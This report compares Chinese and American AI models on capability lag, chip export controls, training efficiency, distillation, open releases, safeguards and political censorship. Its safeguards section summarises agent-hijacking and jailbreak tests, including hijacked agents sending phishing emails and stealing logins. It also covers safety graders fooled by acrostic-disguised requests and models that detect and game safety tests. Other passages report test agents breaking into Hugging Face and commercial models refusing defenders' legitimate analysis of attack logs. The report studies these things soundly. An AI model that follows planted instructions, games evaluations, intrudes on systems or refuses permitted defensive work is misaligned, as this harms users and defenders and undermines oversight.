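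CAISI's methods are mostly sound. It committed to its set of tests before seeing V4 Pro's results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, a finding it might have left out if it were writing propaganda. Epoch, which doesn't work for the Commerce Department, found broadly similar lags. However, CAISI chose the subjects, and a set of tests with less hacking and more school mathematics would probably have put DeepSeek closer to the American models.

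Chinese sources have the opposite incentive. In the state-owned China Daily, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. But the same article quotes Yu Xiaohui, former president of a Chinese government research academy, who saw weaknesses in how Chinese models handle harder reasoning and use tools. This agrees fairly well with CAISI's table, and Yu had no obvious reason to overstate the American lead.

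### Models that outsiders cannot test

Outsiders usually test models older than the ones developers are competing with. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 matches capabilities of advanced U.S. AI models* (2026) points out that the rankings that placed K3 near the top left out Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model. CAISI did get access to Mythos Preview, and including it widens the American lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench from 19 points to 36, though it makes little difference on several other tests.

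Delays between building and releasing a model can also distort the measured lag. If American companies held each new model for four months before release and Chinese companies for one, a measured lag of six months would mean a real lag of nine. The real lag could also be shorter than the measured one, since nobody outside DeepSeek or Alibaba knows what unreleased models they have. The distortion matters most if AI speeds up AI research, because a developer can use an unreleased model for that research.

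### The gap in December 2026

The tests above are somewhat old. CAISI's July comparisons predate DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.4 and the newest American models. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and claims that the model, which has 750 billion parameters, performs like one with two or three trillion. Even if that is true, GLM-5.4 may not match the frontier.

News from late November suggests that the lag may grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Zhipu is behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and may not release it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that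 American restrictions could lead to a lag of up to nine months.

As of December 2026, the best released Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind the best released American ones on hard tasks, and close to level on easy ones. *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that favours a tough line on China, gives a wider range of three to 12 months (Huxiu's Chinese translation, 2026). The lag may have shrunk during 2026, but this is less certain than headlines suggest. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months in spring to six in summer, but the two figures are for models from different companies, and one revision of Epoch's index changed its estimate of the lag by more than two months.

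A lead of four to eight months would give American developers as a group some time for extra testing, but not enough for the year-long pause that a two-year lead would allow. Gan assumed a similar lead, six months, when calculating how long a pause could last. However, governments act on the gap they believe exists, and the most widely quoted figures make the two countries look nearly level.

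## How data, chips and training methods shape the competition

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models, although the United States has restricted their supply of advanced chips since 2022. This is partly because developers can often find substitutes for inputs they lack. A company with few chips can design a model that needs less computation, and a company that is behind can train its model on the outputs of a leading model. American developers can use most of the same methods but need them less.

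### Does a larger population mean better data?

In 2018 the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* that data would give China the kind of advantage that oil gives Saudi Arabia. China had a very large online population and looser privacy rules than Europe. Lee also thought progress now depended more on plentiful data and many competent engineers than on new ideas. Reviewers in *Foreign Affairs* replied that Lee had overgeneralised the usefulness of Chinese data.

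Lee's argument suited the AI of the time. A payment app learns to spot fraud from its own users' payments, so having more users helps. Language models learn mainly from text, and payment records teach them very little about subjects such as chemistry. Developers in both countries can download Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web. More than 40% of its pages are in English and about 5% are in Chinese, although roughly a fifth of the world's internet users are Chinese.

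Chinese text online also has problems of quality and access. Much of it sits inside apps such as WeChat, where outsiders can't easily collect it. That may help Tencent, which owns WeChat, but it doesn't help DeepSeek. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, researchers noticed that many of the longest Chinese entries in its vocabulary were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. Software builds the vocabulary from strings that occur often, so OpenAI's Chinese text must have contained plenty of spam, much of which better filtering would have removed.

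Lee's idea isn't absurd even for text. If a billion people each typed 100 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a day, they would produce about 36 trillion in a year, slightly more than the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. But most of that text would be private small talk, and American companies have users in far more countries.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes priorities for training data that depend little on the size of China's population. The company's engineers removed mass-produced web pages to avoid *model collapse*, in which models get worse by training on other models' output. They kept mathematics and code at the core of the training data, sought out scientific papers and added text in more languages.

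Developers can also create *synthetic data*, which is training material written by AI models. For example, a model tries a mathematics problem eight times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. DeepSeek uses a method of this kind, which can continue as long as there are problems to set and chips to run them on. Developers can therefore make up for part of a data shortage by using more compute, which China has less of.

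### Police cameras and commercial software

Lee's argument is stronger for facial recognition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A firm that works for the police can gain access to street video that private companies don't otherwise have. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

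A government contract also brings money, reputation and connections, so the economists couldn't simply compare firms with and without one. They classed a police contract as data-rich if the local government had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and as data-poor otherwise. They then compared how much firms' software output changed after a first contract of each kind.

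Firms with data-rich police contracts released about two more new commercial products over three years than firms with data-poor ones. They also produced more government software, so the police work didn't crowd out the commercial work. Before the contracts, output in the two groups had followed similar paths, which makes it less likely that the police had picked firms that were already speeding up. Beraja and colleagues tested and rejected other explanations, such as easier access to capital and ties to local officials.

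The result is fairly convincing for this industry, though the measure is crude. The program that sorted software by intended customer had a median accuracy of 72%, and two extra products could be important or trivial. By comparison, Megvii, the industry leader, listed 103 software releases when it applied to sell shares.

The study compares Chinese firms with each other, so it can't show that China has an advantage over the United States. Police video is also of little use for training a chatbot. Other government records, such as medical files or court documents, might be more useful. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data.

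### American chip controls, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

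The department closed this gap in October 2023. It changed the technical limits and required companies to notify it of certain sales of chips just below them, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary for exporters. In December 2024 it tightened the rules again, partly to stop China from making advanced chips itself.

The Biden administration's last major rule, in January 2025, went much further. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes worldwide licensing for advanced chips and new controls on the parameters of closed models. The Trump administration announced within months that it would not enforce the rule, but did not rescind it until November 2026. In 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia had to write off billions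 of dollars' worth of stock. It relaxed another control that November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, suspended for one year a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025).

In January 2026 the US government loosened the controls on chips themselves. Until then, its default had been to refuse licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application for sales to China on its merits. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer, an American laboratory must test the chips, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. Refusal remained the default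 for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s in China than in Malaysia.

In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever the chips go. But a company that can't buy a chip can still rent time on someone else's, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. Chinese developers rented chips this way in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere.

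The US rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by using foreign data centres. Foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get American licences within 90 days or risk losing future supplies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now also need licences, except for American companies' own data centres there. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. This could become a new loophole, because Alibaba runs online shops, ByteDance runs TikTok, and both develop frontier models. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and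 export controls among the disputes they left open.

The controls have thus changed over time and left gaps. AsiaOne reports that before the November rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Chinese developers therefore had many chips, so if their models improved quickly in those years, that doesn't prove that chips are unimportant.

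### Getting more out of each chip

When compute is scarce, developers have more reason to use designs that do less arithmetic for each token (a word or part of a word). An ordinary, or *dense*, model uses all its parameters to process every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many small networks, called experts, and a *router* that picks a few of them for each token.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 experts. In each layer, a router picks six of them for each token, and one additional expert always runs. Each expert has about 66 million parameters, so the experts together hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. A single token uses only about 28 billion of these, plus about 21 billion in parts that every token passes through, or 49 billion in total.

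Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. This gives the following estimates for V4 Pro and for a dense model of the same size:

| | Dense model | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Operations to train on one token | 9.6 trillion | 0.29 trillion |
| Operations to train on 33 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

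A mixture-of-experts design cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 33 compared with a dense model of the same size, 1.6 trillion parameters. That figure overstates the benefit, because the dense model would probably perform better and no developer with a shortage of chips would build it. Still, a mixture of experts usually performs much better than a dense model that needs the same amount of computation.

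DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed to process long documents. A model normally compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation when there are a million of them. Some layers of V4 Pro merge every 128 earlier entries into one, leaving about 7,800 to compare. Others merge every four, then compare the new token with only the 1,024 most relevant results. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as the older V3.2 and 10% as much memory for earlier text.

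These savings have drawbacks. The model must keep all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory even though it uses few at a time. At four bits each, they take up 800 gigabytes, so it would take six H200s just to store them. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data, which was the H800's weak point. DeepSeek wrote software that sends data while the chips are calculating. Routing also made training unstable, and one of the fixes slowed training by about 20% whenever it was switched on.

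American developers use sparse designs too. Google researchers did much of the early work on them, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, activates about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so a competitor with more chips can copy them and keep its advantage. Efficient methods let a developer do more with its chips, but they don't make up for a shortage if its competitors use them too.

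### Learning from a rival's model

A developer can save even more by distilling a stronger model. In the simplest version, it sends that model (the *teacher*) many questions and trains its own (the *student*) on the answers. The teacher's developer has already paid for the failed experiments. The student also learns more from each example than it would by trial and error, because a worked solution of 2,000 tokens shows it what to write at 2,000 points, while a program that checks the final answer only reports whether that answer was right.

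DeepSeek uses a more precise form of distillation on its own models. It trains separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then uses them as teachers to combine their skills in one student. The student writes an answer, and at each token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives two possible words 90% and 10%. The difference is 0.51 for a student that gives each word 50%, 0.04 for one that gives them 80% and 20%, and zero for a perfect match. Using this method on one's own models is ordinary, uncontroversial engineering. An outsider usually can't use it on a competitor's closed model because the outsider receives the text but not all the probabilities.

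Some AI companies say that competitors have distilled their models against the terms of service. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

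DeepSeek's researchers denied part of the charge when *Nature* reviewed their paper on R1 in 2025. They said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. A Chinese model's output can therefore resemble ChatGPT's, or even identify the model as ChatGPT, without deliberate distillation. Critics called the complaints hypocritical because American developers had themselves trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The criticism is a reasonable point about fairness, but it doesn't address whether the alleged distillation took place.

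Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. If its figures are right, the 16 million answers would have cost about $480,000, assuming 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. It is harder to estimate how much the answers helped. A few thousand well-chosen examples can noticeably improve a model in post-training, so DeepSeek's alleged share could have helped even though it would come to only 0.3 billion tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of V4 Pro's pre-training data.

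Distillation has limits even when nobody prevents it. A developer can't train a student model on the outputs of a model that another company keeps internal, and American companies often hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. The developer also needs a good base model and enough chips to train it.

### Why release a model for free?

Publishing a model's parameters makes particular sense for a company that is behind its competitors and short of chips. Customers can run the model on their own hardware, so the developer needs fewer chips to serve them. Foreign companies that wouldn't send data to a Chinese server may accept a model that runs on their own servers. A company with a second-best model also gives up less revenue than the leader would by letting people download it.

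The Chinese government encourages this. Jin and colleagues find three aims in its policy documents: to attract developers, to influence technical standards and to depend less on foreign technology. The first of these documents dates from 2015, well before the chip controls.

Developers elsewhere also improve open models at no cost to the original company. Jin and colleagues used scores from a public leaderboard to compare 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions modified by other developers. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. Some of this is due to selection, however. One small Qwen model had 207 modified versions, and the best of that many will often score well by luck or because somebody tuned it to the test.

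The researchers mainly wanted to know whether American restrictions pushed China towards open AI. They counted how often developers made their own copies ("forks") of software projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For every thousand projects related to language models, copying rose by 143 copies a week in the group associated with China and by 12 in the American group.

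The difference is large, but several features of the method weaken it:

- Jin and colleagues inferred the country from the time of day, and assigned every copy made before 18:00 to China. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's normally are, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and most of the American morning.
- The week before the October 2022 rule was a national holiday in China. Some of the increase afterwards may just be people returning to work, although a comparison with unrelated software projects partly guards against this.
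- DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of that month's rule, and a popular new model can cause a burst of copying by itself.

The study also found that China pulled ahead of the United States in the number of papers on topics such as compression and cheaper training after the 2022 export controls. Chinese AI research was growing quickly in general, so this lead could have grown even if the same share of China's researchers had worked on efficiency throughout. That share would be a better measure than the number of papers.

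The study is therefore consistent with the idea that American pressure made open AI more attractive in China, but it can't show that it did. Jin and colleagues are mostly careful to call their results associations.

### Whom does withholding a model delay?

American companies keep their best models closed partly for safety, and Chinese open releases weaken that policy by giving people an alternative. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically as a race to find substitutes. In the model, each group has a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining a comparable model another way, such as through theft, distillation or a foreign release. If that rate is λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and a share e^(−λt) of the group still has no substitute after t years. A public release at that point would make a difference only to that share.

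Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for defenders, such as people who maintain hospital software. Casual attackers have almost no alternative.

| Group | Average wait if the model stays closed | Has a substitute after a year anyway | Still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 12.6 months | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 50% | 50% |
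| Casual attackers | Very long | Almost none | Almost all |

With these rates, keeping the model closed delays defenders longer than it delays the most capable attackers. That is not enough to justify a release, because a release would also help nearly all the casual attackers and could not be undone. With a rate of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, a release would help 82% of the attackers and only 22% of the defenders.

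Commey compares four policies and finds that, under the main assumptions, the best is to give selected defenders the AI model about 20 months before everyone else. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards is best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey widens the ranges of the assumptions, permanent control rises to 32%, compared with 33% for release with safeguards. Nobody has measured the rates in Commey's model, so it is more useful for identifying what to find out than for choosing a policy.

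Refusals by commercial models can delay defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. After AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack code, so they completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on the company's own computers. One case can't show how often this happens, and AI companies could also solve the problem by giving approved defenders special access.

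A model that anyone may download can still require more chips than many users have. Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters 11 days after announcing the model, but recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Many small defenders and most casual attackers lack that much hardware.

### Do controls slow China or redirect it?

Commey's rates add up across routes, which helps explain why closing one route may achieve less than expected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese developer could match an American model through its own research at a rate of 0.40 a year, through distillation at 0.30 and through other developers' open releases at 0.25. The total rate is 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of 12.6 months. Stopping all distillation would lengthen the wait to 18.5 months if the developer put no more effort into the other routes. In practice, it would probably put more effort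 into them, making the wait shorter than that.

More efficient training methods also shorten the delay caused by a chip shortage. If controls leave a Chinese developer with a quarter of its rival's compute, and better methods make a given amount of compute go R times as far each year, the developer reaches the rival's present level after ln 4 / ln R years without any extra chips. Barnett cited estimates of R between 3 and 60, which give delays of about 15 months and 4 months. Controls can therefore push a developer towards efficient methods and still leave it behind its rival.

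The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that American chip controls slow Chinese developers. They have rented chips abroad, and Moonshot expects longer gaps between major models if it loses access to those chips. But Epoch AI's measurements of the Chinese lag begin in 2023, after the first controls, so they can't show whether the controls widened it. It is also uncertain whether the controls pushed Chinese developers toward efficient designs and open weights. France's Mistral, which faced no American chip controls, published an open-weight mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, so companies with less money than the leaders may choose these approaches anyway.

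The November 2026 rule offers a better test, because data centres have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. If controls mainly slow China, developers that relied on rented foreign chips should fall further behind than those with their own. If the developers that rented chips instead shift more strongly towards small, sparse models and their lag does not grow, that would suggest controls mainly redirect their work. Large sales of H200s would test the effect of easing the shortage. If Chinese developers with plenty of chips started to keep their best models closed, scarcity was probably a major reason for their openness. If they kept publishing them, government policy and the hope of winning users would be better explanations.

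For now, the controls probably both delay the largest training runs and give Chinese developers one more reason to be efficient and open. The size of the delay is very uncertain. To estimate it well, researchers would need to know how many chips each developer uses, including rented and smuggled ones.

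## How models from different countries differ in safeguards and political content

Two models with similar capabilities can behave very differently. One may refuse a request that the other carries out, or give a different description of Taiwan's status. Researchers usually test a model's *safeguards*, the training and filters meant to stop it from doing harm, separately from its political content. But the two overlap, because a refusal to discuss Chinese policy towards ethnic minorities counts as safe behaviour in some tests and as censorship in others.

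### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). One test measured *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

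Another test covered *jailbreaking*, which means wording a forbidden request so that it gets past the model's training. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates themselves are less dramatic. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The questions were all about Chinese history and politics, so an English speaker who mostly asked about other things would rarely have noticed these narratives.

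By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated system designed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser code. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI also found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

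These results show that a Chinese open-weight model can resist common attacks fairly well. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't measure how much any one developer improved.

The comparison also mixes a model's nationality with how people access it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it used the American models through their developers' services, which add filters separate from the model's own training. Zhipu's service may have filters that CAISI did not test. The comparison is relevant to a company that wants to run a downloaded model, but it may not be relevant to someone who uses a chatbot on a website. Open weights also make safeguards easier to remove, in OpenAI's gpt-oss as much as in GLM-5.2. Some of the gap between Chinese and American safeguards is therefore due to differences between open and closed models.

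### Why "safer" depends on the test

A Chinese benchmark from August 2026 seems at first to contradict CAISI. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ELBench*, tested nine models for use in education. One part consisted of 250 requests that the benchmark's writers thought a model should refuse, and another of 100 adversarial prompts, which try to trick a model into a harmful answer. The scores, in per cent, were:

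| Model | Requests it should refuse | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-InnoSpark (China) | 99.7 | 72.8 |
| GLM-5.1 (China) | 99.0 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | 97.0 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 94.7 | 43.0 |
| InnoSpark-235B (China) | 75.4 | 56.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro (China) | 61.1 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (US) | 50.4 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (US) | 42.0 | 54.2 |
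| GPT-5.4 (US) | 39.5 | 100 |

Four of the six Chinese models refused 94.7–99.7% of the requests in the first column, while the American models refused 39.5–50.4%. The other two Chinese models, ByteDance's Doubao and the education model InnoSpark-235B, fell in between.

Some requests involved harms that most countries recognise, such as breaches of privacy, illegal activity and dangerous instructions. Others involved content that is sensitive in China in particular, including state governance, "core values", ethnicity and religion. The gap in refusal rates between the Chinese models and the others was 28.9 percentage points larger for the second kind (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 38.5). Much of the gap therefore reflects Chinese norms, but not all of it, because the Chinese models also refused more of the requests about widely recognised harms. Jiang and colleagues say that a high refusal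 rate on content sensitive in China is desirable only in some places.

The models rank differently on the adversarial prompts. GPT-5.4, which refused the fewest requests in the first test, got a perfect score in the second, as did Doubao. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused nearly all the plainly worded requests but scored only 43% on disguised ones, which fits CAISI's finding that jailbreaks worked very well on an older DeepSeek model. Google's Gemini did worse than three of the four Chinese general-purpose models, so a model's nationality is a poor guide to how well it handles adversarial prompts.

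A school in Shanghai that must keep its pupils away from forbidden subjects might reasonably choose GLM-5.1. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers should care more about hijacking, which *ELBench* doesn't cover. Refusals may also make models less useful for teaching. Models with higher safety scores tended to score lower on practical teaching. The correlation is strong (−0.83), but it comes from only nine models and 45 teaching tasks.

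The wording of a safety test can affect the results more than the choice of model. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four Chinese models on 538 risky questions in Chinese and 8,877 disguised versions of them. The models gave unsafe answers to 0.93–3.35% of the plain questions and 11.68–30.05% of the disguised ones. The study also tested seven AI models that grade answers for safety. No grader was best at both catching unsafe answers and accepting safe ones, and all seven missed more unsafe answers when the request was hidden in an acrostic. Two studies that use different graders can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

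Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the research lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can do this. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. If so, the tests of 2025 may have overstated American safeguards more than Chinese ones, and later improvements in Chinese models' results may partly reflect test recognition rather than better safeguards.

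### How law and training shape political answers

China regulates the content of AI services directly. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how these rules are enforced. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed registration. The regulator then audits companies and can punish them. During a 2025 campaign, for example, companies tightened their filters for politically sensitive content.

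A Chinese technical standard from 2024 asks developers to show that their model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These thresholds would explain the *ELBench* results fairly well. Three of the four Chinese general-purpose models refused about 95% or more of the forbidden requests, and all four answered nearly every harmless one.

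The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they do not directly bind a foreign company that runs a downloaded Chinese model. But developers usually train one model for both Chinese services and download, so the downloaded model keeps whatever they trained into it for the Chinese market.

The United States has no comparable law on what a public chatbot may say about politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an example of the ideology to avoid. Companies can still sell any model to other customers, so the order is much weaker than the Chinese rules, although a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust the model it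 sells to the public too.

A model can absorb a government's views from its training text even if the government gives the developer no orders. *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* study by Waight, Yang and colleagues, found that across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, since these countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers also studied China in detail. They found text from state-coordinated media in training data and evidence that it can influence a model's answers. American developers also train on Chinese web pages, so their models are affected too. The problem may be growing, as Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models could complete phrases from Chinese state media substantially more often than older ones.

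Post-training then rewards some answers over others. Developers choose what to reward partly based on the tests they want to do well on. China Media Project (2025) points out that two standard Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, check whether a model can discuss China's political system "correctly". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have all reported high scores on them. Finally, a hosted service can add its own filters. Pan and Xu saw some Chinese services delete whole conversations, which would not happen with a downloaded model.

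### Answers by country of origin

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set until each question had been asked 100 times. The questions covered events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, topics from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

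The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some made things up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models.

Pan and Xu tested other explanations. If Chinese training text caused the whole gap, switching to English should have removed most of it, but language made less difference than country of origin. If the Chinese models were simply weaker or built for different customers, they should also have refused many of the 30 less sensitive questions, but they refused far fewer. ChatGLM, which refused least, was a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. These results are consistent with the law being a major cause. But ChatGLM is only one early model from a university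 spin-off, and three of the four Chinese models date from 2023. Pan and Xu say that their study cannot prove causation.

Refusals have since become a worse measure of political influence. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked 25 recent models hundreds of questions and found that the newest Chinese models, except DeepSeek's, rarely refused. They often endorsed official positions instead, but sometimes criticised the government. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the main areas. Chinese models filled most of the pro-China end of Ozerov's ranking, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked slightly more pro-China than Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro.

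Ozerov explicitly counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, portrays the government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with state authority. A tester in Beijing could use the same answers to measure how anti-China the American models are. Some official positions are true, such as the claim that poverty in China has fallen enormously, and a test shouldn't penalise a model for stating them. CAISI avoids part of this problem by counting only inaccurate or misleading narratives, but someone still has to decide which narratives are misleading.

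Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, tried to avoid choosing a neutral point. In late 2024 they had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model rated how positive its own description was. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more positively than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more positively.

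The models differed most along a dimension running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation between combinations of model and language. A second dimension, which includes criticism of China, accounted for 11.3%. Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards the United States and Europe, while Baidu's leaned towards China and Russia, perhaps because Baidu sells mainly in China.

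The regional comparison has some weaknesses. The models ranged from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The two models from Arab countries stood out most, and one of them had only 9 billion. A small model contains less information about obscure politicians, although Buyl and colleagues discarded descriptions that didn't match Wikipedia. Each model also graded its own text, so if a model graded generously, its descriptions would seem more favorable than they were.

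Buyl and colleagues conclude that neutrality is too poorly defined for governments to enforce, and that rules requiring it invite political abuse. This is a fair criticism of the American order, which lets officials decide what counts as ideological. The researchers would rather have developers disclose the choices that shape a model's views. Disclosure would be less useful against the Chinese rules, since companies' duty to promote official values is already public.

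### Answers by language

Chinese models change their answers more than American ones when the question is in Chinese. CAISI found this with Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. The model was "minimally censored" in Spanish and Arabic. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, found the same pattern with Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek, including on questions about other countries' politics.

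| Test | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V3.1: misleading party narratives | 5% | 12% |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking: party talking points | 7% | 26% |
| CEIAS, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek: significant official framing, top ten topics | 24% | 59% |

The rows are not comparable because their questions and definitions differ. CAISI changed its question set between the first two rows.

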